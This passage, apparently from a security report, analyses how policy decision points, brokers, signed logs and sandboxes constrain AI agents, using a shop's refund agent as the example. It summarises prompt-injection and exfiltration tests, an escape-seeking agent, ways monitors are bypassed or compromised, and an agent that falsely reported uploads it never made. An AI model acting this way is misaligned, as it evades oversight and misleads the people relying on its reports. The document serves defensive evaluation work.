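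*Agenra* explicitly acknowledges that an isolated monitor can still rely on false information. In its central example, an agent may send one report to Alice, whose address the application doesn't know in advance. The policy names the directory lookup that must supply the address and doesn't accept one from any other tool. If a second lookup returns a different address, the monitor stops trusting both for the rest of the task. But if the directory was already compromised, it can return the attacker's address every time, and the monitor will follow its policy and let the agent send the report there.

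The shop could use the same technique for the card on order 1187. A customer's message then couldn't supply a new card, and the refund would stop if the card changed partway through the task. But a card that someone had altered a week earlier would still pass the check. To catch this, the shop could have the decision point compare the card with the payment company's record of the original purchase, so that an attacker would have to corrupt two systems.

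Part of Agenra is a small core that its developers wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The proofs cover how the core applies limits, lookups and approvals. They don't cover everything a correct refund would depend on:

| Part of the system | What the shop would have to trust |
|---|---|
| Policy | The rules express what the shop wants |
| Translation in Python | The core receives the policy and the request unchanged |
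| Lookups | The order database returns the right card |
| Tool declarations | The refund tool does what its declaration states and nothing more |
| Reviewer | The manager judged the request correctly |
| Dispatch | The program runs exactly the call that the core approved |

The tool declarations are easy to get wrong. In one test, a tool's declaration listed only some of the deletions the tool performed, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The same problem would occur if a refund tool's declaration mentioned one item but the tool refunded the whole order.

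Policies also change, and a small change can have odd effects. Suppose order 1187 contained a lamp and a separate shade, and both arrived broken. The policy has two permissions, which the monitor tries in order:

1. One refund for the shade.
2. One refund for the lamp.

An agent has two single-use permissions, the first to refund a shade and the second to refund a lamp. It can refund the lamp and then the shade. If someone broadens the first permission to cover either item, refunding the lamp uses up that permission, because it is the first that matches. The agent then can't make the legitimate refund for the shade. Worse, it can improperly refund the lamp again under the second permission.

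Agenra can check whether a revised policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one did. Its developers tested this on 51 revisions they wrote, and it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that lost some. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, a revision that lets the agent send Alice's report twice instead of once would be certified, because the agent can still do everything it could before.

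A policy's safety must be checked separately, and Tether provides a way to do this. The person writing the policy states an outcome that must never happen, such as secret data reaching an outside server, and a language model looks for a proof in Lean that no sequence of permitted actions leads there. Lean checks the proof, so an invalid proof from the model won't pass. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties of their 24-rule policy. The proofs hold for sequences of any length, but they cover only Tether's simplified representation of actions. If Tether mistranslates a system call, the proof doesn't apply to what actually happened.

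When Sistla and colleagues told an AI agent to get past the monitor, it succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version. One cause was a gap in how Tether tracked files with more than one name. After two rounds of repairs, the rate fell to zero in their small test environment.

The shop can use the idea without formal proofs. It could write down a few outcomes that must never occur, such as a refund larger than the price of the order, and test every new version of the policy against them. Someone who didn't write the rules should choose these outcomes, because whoever wrote the rules is likely to overlook the same cases again.

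### Instructions within the user's authority

Suppose customer 552 asks an AI agent when her parcel will arrive. An old support ticket contains a hidden instruction to cancel her other order, and the agent tries to follow it. She is allowed to cancel her own orders, so the cancellation request passes every check on her identity and permissions.

The signatures in *aiAuthZ* stop an attacker from claiming to be someone else. But Kodathala acknowledges in the threat model that an injected instruction acting under the current user's authority is restricted only by that user's limits on arguments and frequency. Those limits work fairly well for refunds. Because the rules require money to go back to the original card, an outsider has little to gain from a $40 refund, though a dishonest customer could still profit from one. Cancellations and changes of address are more worrying, because they can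 harm the customer without breaking any limit.

The oracle in Kairos addresses this by comparing a doubtful action with the user's task. This works less well when the task is to follow a document, as it routinely is for a support agent working through tickets. On a benchmark whose attacker repeatedly rewrote its instructions to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% when the agent had no defence. According to Hempel and colleagues, the successful attacks targeted tasks that gave a document authority, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

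A stronger defence is to ask the customer. Before a cancellation, the decision point could send her a message with the order number and a confirmation button, using fixed text that the model can't alter. The order would be cancelled only if she pressed the button, so the hidden instruction couldn't cancel it by itself. This adds a step, and people confirm things without reading them, so the shop should reserve it for actions that are hard to undo. A $40 refund to the customer's own card may not need it.

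### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Three teams at the shop have rules about broken goods. One lets the agent refund up to $50, another lets it order a replacement, and the third lets it give up to $50 in store credit as an apology. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they let the agent refund a cracked $40 lamp, replace it and give the customer $50 in credit.

The fix is to limit total compensation for each damage claim and keep the running total in the decision point's own storage. This works only if all three actions go through the same decision point and somebody has anticipated the combination.

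Combinations of permitted actions that leak information are harder to list. In Microsoft's example, an agent finds a confidential personnel document through a permitted search and then summarises it in a permitted chat message. Microsoft's toolkit offers filters for patterns such as card numbers, but a reworded summary may not contain any. Microsoft also warns that an agent may keep an email credential from one task while it works on the next, which gives an attacker more actions to combine. A broker avoids that problem because the agent never holds the credential.

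Sistla and colleagues handle sequences with labels. Each file has a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and a copy takes the label of its source. Suppose the shop's agent may upload a daily status report to an outside website:

| Step | Verdict | Label of the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Allow | Public |
| Copy the customer list into the report | Allow | Sensitive |
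| Upload the report again | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third steps use the same command, so a decision point with no memory would have to treat them alike. With labels, one rule against uploading sensitive files covers the sequence, and it still works if the agent copies the list through ten temporary files. Tether also labels the agent's working context after the agent reads a sensitive file, because anything the agent writes later might contain what it read.

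Labels are less useful to a shop that keeps its customer list in a database, as most do, because Tether can block database queries but doesn't follow data through them. The shop's decision point could instead use a cruder rule and block the agent from sending messages outside the company for the rest of any session in which it has looked up more than one customer. This would also block some legitimate work, such as emailing a customer after looking up two who share an address.

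Some harmful actions break no rule about data. For example, a coding agent may put a deliberate flaw into a file it has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues count 28.2% of the recorded runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as needing a check that understands the content. They suggest pairing Tether with a language model for these cases, but the guarantee would then depend on the model being right.

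Closer supervision of sequences also slows long tasks. On a benchmark of open-ended work, agents under Kairos completed 37.1% of their tasks during attacks, compared with 55.5% without any defence. The loss was larger when later steps depended on actions Kairos was still holding. Hempel and colleagues point out that no existing benchmark includes an attack made up of individually legitimate steps, so the low attack rates measured on these benchmarks are weak evidence about this threat.

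Refusals can also reveal information about the policy or the records behind it. Dobrin and Chmiel list this among the problems their kernel doesn't yet address.

### A compromised decision point

An attacker who controls the decision point can sign an "allow" decision for a $4,000 refund. The broker will find a valid signature, the right request hash and an unused approval identifier, so it will pay the refund. Kodathala accepts that a fully compromised gateway host defeats *aiAuthZ*. Kairos and Tether also assume that the monitor and the machine it runs on are trustworthy.

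The shop can limit the damage by giving the broker a few rules of its own. The broker could refuse any refund above the price of the order, and any refund over $50 that lacks a manager's signature. The manager would sign with a key that the decision point doesn't hold. A cap of $2,000 a day across all customers would limit the total lost to many small refunds. These checks need little code, and they still apply when the decision point returns false approvals. They should run on a different machine under different administrators, or the same break-in could compromise both the checks and the decision point.

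Logs are the next line of defence. The hash chain introduced earlier uses this formula:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n−1) || entry(n) )
```

Suppose a hash-chained log records a $4,000 refund. An attacker who controls the log can change the amount to $40 and recompute the hashes from that entry onwards, so that the altered chain looks consistent.

External anchoring exposes this. Every hour, the shop sends the newest hash to a system that the attacker doesn't control, perhaps one belonging to its auditor. If the hash sent at noon was for entry 5,000, the altered log's hash for that entry won't match it. The attacker can still rewrite entries made since the last copy, but a shorter interval leaves fewer of them exposed. Sending one 32-byte hash every minute would take almost no bandwidth or storage.

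Privacy law can require the shop to delete a customer's data, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody may alter. The design in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each entry. The gateway honours a deletion request by clearing the encrypted contents and keeping the row, so the chain stays intact.

A chain can't show that an entry was true when the decision point wrote it, or that the decision point recorded every refund. The shop should compare the log with the payment company's statement each day. A payment with no matching entry was made without being logged.

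Dobrin and Chmiel go further by using two signatures. Their kernel signs an entry for each action it allows, and the operator signs the chain with a separate key. The operator creates that key elsewhere, for example on a hardware token, and gives the kernel only the public half. An attacker who takes over the kernel therefore can't produce a replacement history that verifies under the operator's key.

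Outsiders with the public key can also repeat the kernel's decisions. They apply the policy to the recorded request and compare the result with the verdict the kernel signed. If the kernel had started to allow everything, the two verdicts on the $4,000 refund would differ. For the shop, this would work only if the log also kept the facts behind each verdict, such as the daily total at that moment. If a system used the operator's key to sign every new entry automatically, it would sign the attacker's entries too, and the signature would show only that nobody had changed them since.

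Binary attestation can detect an altered kernel installed by an attacker. Signed records link the published kernel to its source code. The kernel's background program compares the fingerprint of the running kernel's image with the one in the operator's signed release and raises an alert if they differ. This comparison wouldn't catch a flaw in the official release, which has the right fingerprint, or a change made only in the running program's memory.

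| Measure | Prevents a wrong refund? | What it can expose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with external anchoring | No | Changes to entries made before the last anchor |
| Operator's signature on the log | No | A substituted history, or verdicts that don't follow from the policy |
| Binary attestation | Not if it only raises an alert | A kernel that differs from the signed release |
| Comparison with the payment statement | No | Payments missing from the log |
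| Manager's signature that the broker checks | Yes, for refunds over $50 | Which manager's key approved a refund |
| The broker's own limits | Yes, above the limits | Attempts to exceed them |

Measures that only expose a wrong refund are still worthwhile, since they can help the shop stop the next one and recover its money. But they depend on somebody reading the alerts. If the shop checks its log once a month, an attack could go unnoticed for up to a month.

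The operator can also be the attacker. An administrator with the operator's key could sign a policy that permits $4,000 refunds, and the kernel would apply it. Dobrin and Chmiel say that others could detect this with the public key but that their system can't prevent it. They plan to require approval from several people but haven't built that yet. The shop can do something similar now by having its deployment system reject any change to the refund rules that a second person hasn't approved, as long as neither person can turn off that requirement.

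The table below compares the threats with four measures. "Unavoidable enforcement" means that only the broker can pay, and only when it has a valid verdict.

| Threat | Process separation | Message authentication | Replay protection | Unavoidable enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile code in the application changes the rules | Prevents it, with separate accounts and protected files | No effect | No effect | No effect |
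| An outsider forges or alters a message | No effect | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Someone reuses an old request or verdict | No effect | Not enough, because the copy is authentic | Prevents it | No effect |
| The application ignores a denial | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents it |
| The request describes the refund falsely | No effect | No effect | No effect | Fixes the amount, order and card, but not the reason |
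| The rules or the order records are wrong | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| An injected instruction stays within the customer's authority | No effect | No effect | No effect | Holds the loss to what the policy permits |
| Permitted actions combine into harm | Protects the running totals | No effect | Stops exact repeats only | Brings every payment to the check |
| An attacker controls the decision point | Makes the takeover harder | No effect, because the attacker has the keys | No effect on new verdicts | Helps only if the broker has limits of its own |
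| An operator approves a harmful policy | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the operator can't change the broker's limits |

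## What the tests show

In most published tests of these systems, the control reportedly stopped all or nearly all attacks. That success could come from isolation, from the policy, or from checks on who is asking. If a library inside the application would have blocked the same calls using the same rules, isolation didn't produce the result.

### Dangerous calls from 15 models

For *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. He adapted the scenarios from Agents of Chaos, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had email, files and a command line. Each scenario gave the model dangerous tools and was designed to make it misuse them.

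Every model ran each scenario five times, with different amounts of randomness in its output. Kodathala counted a scenario as an attempt if the model made a dangerous call in at least one run. This measures the worst case, and it can make a rare mistake look common. If a model makes the call in 10% of runs, the chance that it does so at least once in five is

```
1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%
```

Without the gateway, dangerous calls reached the tool in 0% to 75% of scenarios, depending on the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 made none. Qwen3 Max had the 75% rate, but it ran only four scenarios because its provider limited requests. Among the models that ran all eight, the worst two made dangerous calls in five scenarios, and the most expensive model, Opus 4.8, made them in four. Overall, models attempted dangerous calls in 44 of the 116 model-scenario pairings, and the gateway blocked every attempt.

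The policy was almost certain to block the attacks, because Kodathala set the caller's role to someone other than the agent's owner, and the policy reserved the tools that the attacks needed for the owner. He acknowledges that a policy that denies a tool will obviously block it. He claims the benefit is that the outcome is the same for every model, so the shop could switch to a cheaper model without weakening its refund limit. That is an advantage of fixed rules, but a library with the same rules would also have blocked every attack. The scenarios were all attacks, so they also don't show how often the policy would refuse legitimate work.

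In another experiment, Kodathala used a harmless log with an instruction to send data out hidden in the middle. The log ranged from about 500 to about 48,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction in the shortest log and followed it in all the longer ones. Across five models and four log lengths, the models tried to send data out 12 times, and the gateway blocked every attempt. The log's length made no difference to the gateway because its rules don't use the log's text. This benefit, too, comes from the policy and doesn't depend on where it runs.

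### A list of known payees

Kodathala also used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos. He ran two models on 20 pairs of a user's task and a planted instruction. The gateway's main rule allowed payments only to payees on a list. He compared the gateway with spotlighting, which marks outside text in the prompt so the model can recognise it as data.

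| Model | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Gateway | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gateway | 0% | 80% | 40% |

No attack succeeded against either model even without a defence, so the tests couldn't show whether the gateway lowers the success rate. It did block seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes. Some of these calls may not have been enough to achieve the attacker's whole goal.

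The gateway also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which lowered the completion rate from 100% to 80% for both models. This suggests that the test had only five tasks without attacks, so the true reduction could be much larger or smaller than 20 percentage points. Kodathala accepts that the gateway made the agent less useful on this benchmark without reducing successful attacks.

The identity check did not contribute to this result, because the planted instructions were carried out under the user's own identity. Kodathala says that any fixed policy with the same list would have blocked the same calls. The shop's rule that refunds go only to the original card works similarly, and it has a similar drawback when a customer's card has expired.

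### Microsoft's 60 prompts

In April 2026, Microsoft described an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate. The prompts covered a list of risks to AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Microsoft measured a violation rate of 26.67% when the only safeguard was an instruction telling the model to follow the rules. The vendor PolicyLayer gives a 0% violation rate for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit in its blog post *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, but Microsoft's own post gives no rate for the toolkit.

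The percentage fits two different counts:

```
12 / 45 = 26.67%
16 / 60 = 26.67%
```

Microsoft says more than one in four adversarial scenarios led to a violation, which suggests 12 of 45. If the count was instead 16 of 60 and all 16 violations came from adversarial prompts, the attacks succeeded 36% of the time (16 of 45).

A result of zero also needs some allowance for chance. If a test finds no violations in *n* independent attempts, the highest true rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is

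```
1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For 45 attempts, this limit is about 6%. It is only a rough guide, because Microsoft chose its prompts to cover a list of risks rather than at random. A system that refused everything would also have no violations, and Microsoft reports no separate result for the 15 legitimate prompts.

By default, the toolkit runs in the agent's own process. If Microsoft tested that setup, the improvement from 26.67% to 0% didn't need a process boundary. In that case, the test supports checking actions against fixed rules and suggests that a library is enough against attacks that work only by misleading the model. Microsoft says the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection, so the model can still be misled, and any protection comes from refusing the action that follows.

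### Knowing who asked

The best evidence for identity checks comes from a test in *aiAuthZ* that compares versions of the design with parts removed. Kodathala used nine cases from Agents of Chaos that an authorisation system could reasonably address. He reimplemented the policy logic of two other designs, so the results compare components rather than the original products.

| Design | Cases blocked |
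|---|---|
| Signed user messages, roles and rules on arguments | 9 of 9 |
| Rules on arguments, without signed user messages | 4 of 9 |
| Tokens that delegate authority, without rules on arguments | 0 of 9 |

The delegation protocol's zero is a little unfair, as Kodathala notes, because such a protocol needs a policy engine beside it and isn't meant to replace one. The difference between nine and four is more informative because it comes from five cases in which someone other than the owner tried to use a tool that the owner legitimately needed. A policy based only on the action has to allow the tool for both people or deny it to both.

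The shop would have the same problem if another customer asked for a refund on order 1187. The amount is under $50 and the money would go to the original card, so a rule that checks only the amount and the card would accept the request. To reject it, the rule would also have to check the customer's identity.

This result comes from identity checks, and a library that verified the same signatures would also have blocked all nine cases. None of the cases involved hostile code inside the application, which is where isolation would matter.

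Kodathala ran the gateway on a separate virtual machine, with the agent runtime OpenClaw connected to it. A user who wasn't the owner sent a signed message, and the gateway denied the shell command that followed. In another live test, it denied all four dangerous calls a model made. These tests show that requests and denials travel correctly between the agent and the gateway. Nobody tried to take over the agent's machine and change the policy from there, so the tests don't measure how much protection the separate machine adds.

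### The kernel's perfect record

Dobrin and Chmiel tested their kernel on the self-modifying AI system they first built it to govern. They attacked a replica of their production system because the real one holds confidential data.

In one part of the test, they sent the kernel 6,240 adversarial authorisation requests, with attacks such as forged operator instructions and replayed approvals. None obtained an authorisation it shouldn't have. The requests ran in three settings:

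| Setting | Requests | Recorded bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| The decision function in a single process | 100 | 0 |
| A clean virtual machine | 102 | 0 |
| The full service, over HTTP | 6,038 | 0 |

In another part of the tests, an agent built to escape proposed 1,000 changes to the system. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted protected components, including the policy and the kernel itself, and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the operator's kill switch on, it correctly refused another 300 changes, including 91 harmless ones.

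The decision function made no mistakes on the 100 requests run in a single process, where no process boundary separated the test from the function's memory. The refusals must therefore have come from the policy and the signature checks. To test the boundary, an attacker would have had to try to alter the kernel's memory or files directly.

The escape test has a similar limit. All 1,000 proposed changes went to the kernel for a decision, so the test shows that the kernel decided correctly, but not that the agent had no way to make a change without going through the kernel. Preventing such changes is the main advantage Dobrin and Chmiel claim over competing systems.

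The tests also didn't check the assumption that the attacker can't read the operator's signing key or change the policy sidecar's settings. They didn't confirm that the changes the kernel authorised took lasting effect either.

The large number of requests is weaker evidence than it looks. By the formula above, no successes in 704 attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, but they weren't. The tests in the single process, for example, used eight kinds of attack, and repeating them thousands of times is little evidence of whether a ninth kind would work. Dobrin and Chmiel likewise call the result evidence about the attacks they tested, not proof that no others would work.

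A perfect test score can mislead. The Rust kernel had matched its Python predecessor on all 1,000 comparison requests. After deployment, the developers began a daily comparison against the live service. Its first run found nine differences that a smaller, sampled test had missed, some of which affected decisions.

Dobrin and Chmiel designed and ran all these tests themselves. No external red team had assessed a live deployment when they published, and they say such an assessment is the right next step. Outsiders can repeat many of the smaller tests from the published code, but the escape results come from the records of the larger system.

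### Policy engines in 70 projects

Evidence from existing software is also hard to interpret. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects. A harness is the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and permissions. AI agents helped find the relevant code, and human researchers made the final judgements.

Hu reports that every project that runs its tools in containers has a policy engine, compared with 23% of other projects. This could mean that the two features work well together, or that developers who worry about security add both. The survey records which features a project has, not how often its agents cause harm, so it can't show whether either feature works.

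In the survey, "isolation" describes where the agent's tools run, while the shop's question is where the decision point runs. A project could run every tool in a container and still keep its policy engine in the agent's process.

Some of the published figures can't be right. Hu defines "support" as the share of projects that have both features and gives it as 0.89. But only 31% of the projects use containers, so the share with both can't exceed 0.31. "Lift" compares how often the features occur together with how often they would by chance, and Hu gives it as 3.4. The other figures in the survey imply a much smaller value:

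```
share with a policy engine = 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.23 = 0.47
lift = 0.31 / (0.31 × 0.47) = 2.1
```

The two features probably occur together more often than they would by chance, but the association looks weaker than the survey reports. Hu's figures on logs are more directly useful to the shop. Only 5% of the projects have logs designed to reveal tampering, and 40% keep no record of security events.

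### A secret sent to an approved address

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) come closer to separating the effects of the layers, because they tested several combinations of controls on the same tasks. Their coding agent did small jobs, some of which required uploading a status report to an approved address. They planted text with instructions to do something harmful as well, such as adding a secret to the report or changing a protected file.

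The tests used three main controls. A guard inspected each proposed tool call, including the destination of an upload but not its content. A sandbox cut off the network and made the protected files read-only. A mediator outside the sandbox sent the uploads that the guard had approved, much as the shop's broker sends approved refunds. A fourth control, added to the mediator, refused any upload that contained a complete line from a file of secrets.

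Singh and Srinivasa ran 110 trials in a pilot and 300 with a larger set of tasks. They measured harm from the files and messages that actually arrived, not from the controls' own logs.

| Controls | Harm, pilot | Harm, larger set | Harmless tasks completed, pilot | Harmless tasks completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
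| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with the line check | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the observed harm, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. Adding the mediator restored the uploads, but it also delivered secrets with some of them. Nothing had broken through the sandbox. The mediator ran separately and worked as designed, but its rule covered only the destination. A broker at the shop would fail in the same way if it checked that a payment was going to the payment company but didn't check the amount.

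The line check stopped the leaks in the pilot. In the larger set, it missed two uploads that contained a secret value without the rest of its line. Both came from the same task, which the agent ran twice.

Even the sandbox's results don't measure isolation alone, because those configurations also refused some calls before they reached the sandbox. Another 72 trials give cleaner evidence. In some of them, the agent tried to change a protected file under a different name. The guard checked the name in the request and missed the attack. The sandbox stopped it because the operating system applies its restrictions to the file itself. It clearly mattered here where the policy was enforced, but the trials don't show whether it would matter where the policy decision is made.

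Singh and Srinivasa repeated the experiment with two existing products, the guard SafeAgents and the sandbox OpenShell, and found a similar pattern in 80 trials. With OpenShell alone, none of the 12 attacks caused harm, but both legitimate uploads failed. With a mediator added to the two products, the uploads succeeded, but two of the seven attack trials with valid results leaked secrets.

Twelve of the 80 trials had no valid result because the language model that SafeAgents used as a judge failed to produce a readable verdict. SafeAgents blocked the calls in those trials by default. Singh and Srinivasa rightly left these trials unscored, since counting them as successes would have credited the judge with decisions it never made. When they later replayed the judge's inputs with a higher limit on reply length, the judge returned a readable verdict every time.

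They also tried a stricter rule that accepted only a few exact texts. It blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter n instead of a line break. They then changed only the policy, so that it treated the two forms as equal, and it blocked both attacks and accepted both legitimate uploads. After each of the four refusals under the exact rule, the agent claimed that it had published the report, so a test that relied on the agent's account would have recorded four successful uploads.

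These experiments are small. They used one locally run model, attacks that didn't adapt to the defences, and two repeats of each task. Singh and Srinivasa calculate that seeing no harm in 14 trials is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 19%, and seeing none in 36 trials with a rate of up to 8%. They apply these limits only to the tasks they tested. They haven't released their data, so nobody else can check the results yet.

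### A test of the process boundary alone

None of these studies holds the policy fixed and changes only whether the decision point shares a process with the application. Kodathala acknowledges this gap and suggests comparing his gateway with in-process defences on a shared benchmark, with each system set to complete the same share of legitimate tasks. That would be useful, but the systems would still have different policies. Most benchmarks also test only attacks made through text, and against those the same policy should return the same verdicts whether it runs inside or outside the application's process. A suitable experiment therefore has to give the attacker access to that process.

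Researchers could run this experiment with a simulated version of the shop. They would build one decision point and test it both as a library in the host application and as a separate process with its own account and protected files. The model, refund rules, order database, broker and tasks would stay the same. In the library version, the key that signs verdicts would be in the application's memory, because that exposure is part of what the experiment measures.

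The attackers would have four levels of control. The table gives the results that the earlier analysis predicts:

| What the attacker controls | Decision point as a library | Decision point in a separate process |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the model reads | The refund limit holds | The refund limit holds |
| Code inside the host application | The attacker can forge an approval | The refund limit holds |
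| Everything the application's user account can do | The attacker can forge an approval | The refund limit holds, if the accounts and files are properly separate |
| Administrative rights on the machine | The attacker can forge an approval | The attacker can forge an approval |

At the text level, the researchers could record the model's proposals once and send the same ones to both builds, so randomness in the model doesn't affect the comparison. At the other levels, people who didn't build the system should carry out the attacks and adapt them to each build. The level with administrative rights is a check on the experiment, because if the attackers never succeed there, they probably aren't skilled enough for their failures at the other levels to be good evidence that a build is secure.

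The researchers would measure four outcomes:

- **Harm:** the money that leaves the simulated payment service, with refunds that break the rules counted separately from refunds that the rules permit on false facts.
- **False refusals:** the share of legitimate refunds that fail while the service is running, including failures caused by formatting.
- **Delay:** the median and 99th-percentile time for a decision, on a quiet day and a busy one.
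- **Outages:** the minutes in which legitimate refunds are impossible, including after the researchers deliberately crash each component.

If 300 independent attempts at one level produced no forbidden refund, the true rate would plausibly be below 1%. Three hundred copies of one attack wouldn't support that conclusion, so the attackers would need many different methods.

The breakdown of the harm figure by type of attack would matter most to the shop. If attackers inside the application stole much more from the library build, the separate process would be justified. If attackers took about the same from both builds by making false claims that the rules accept, the shop would gain more from better record lookups than from moving policy decisions to a separate process.
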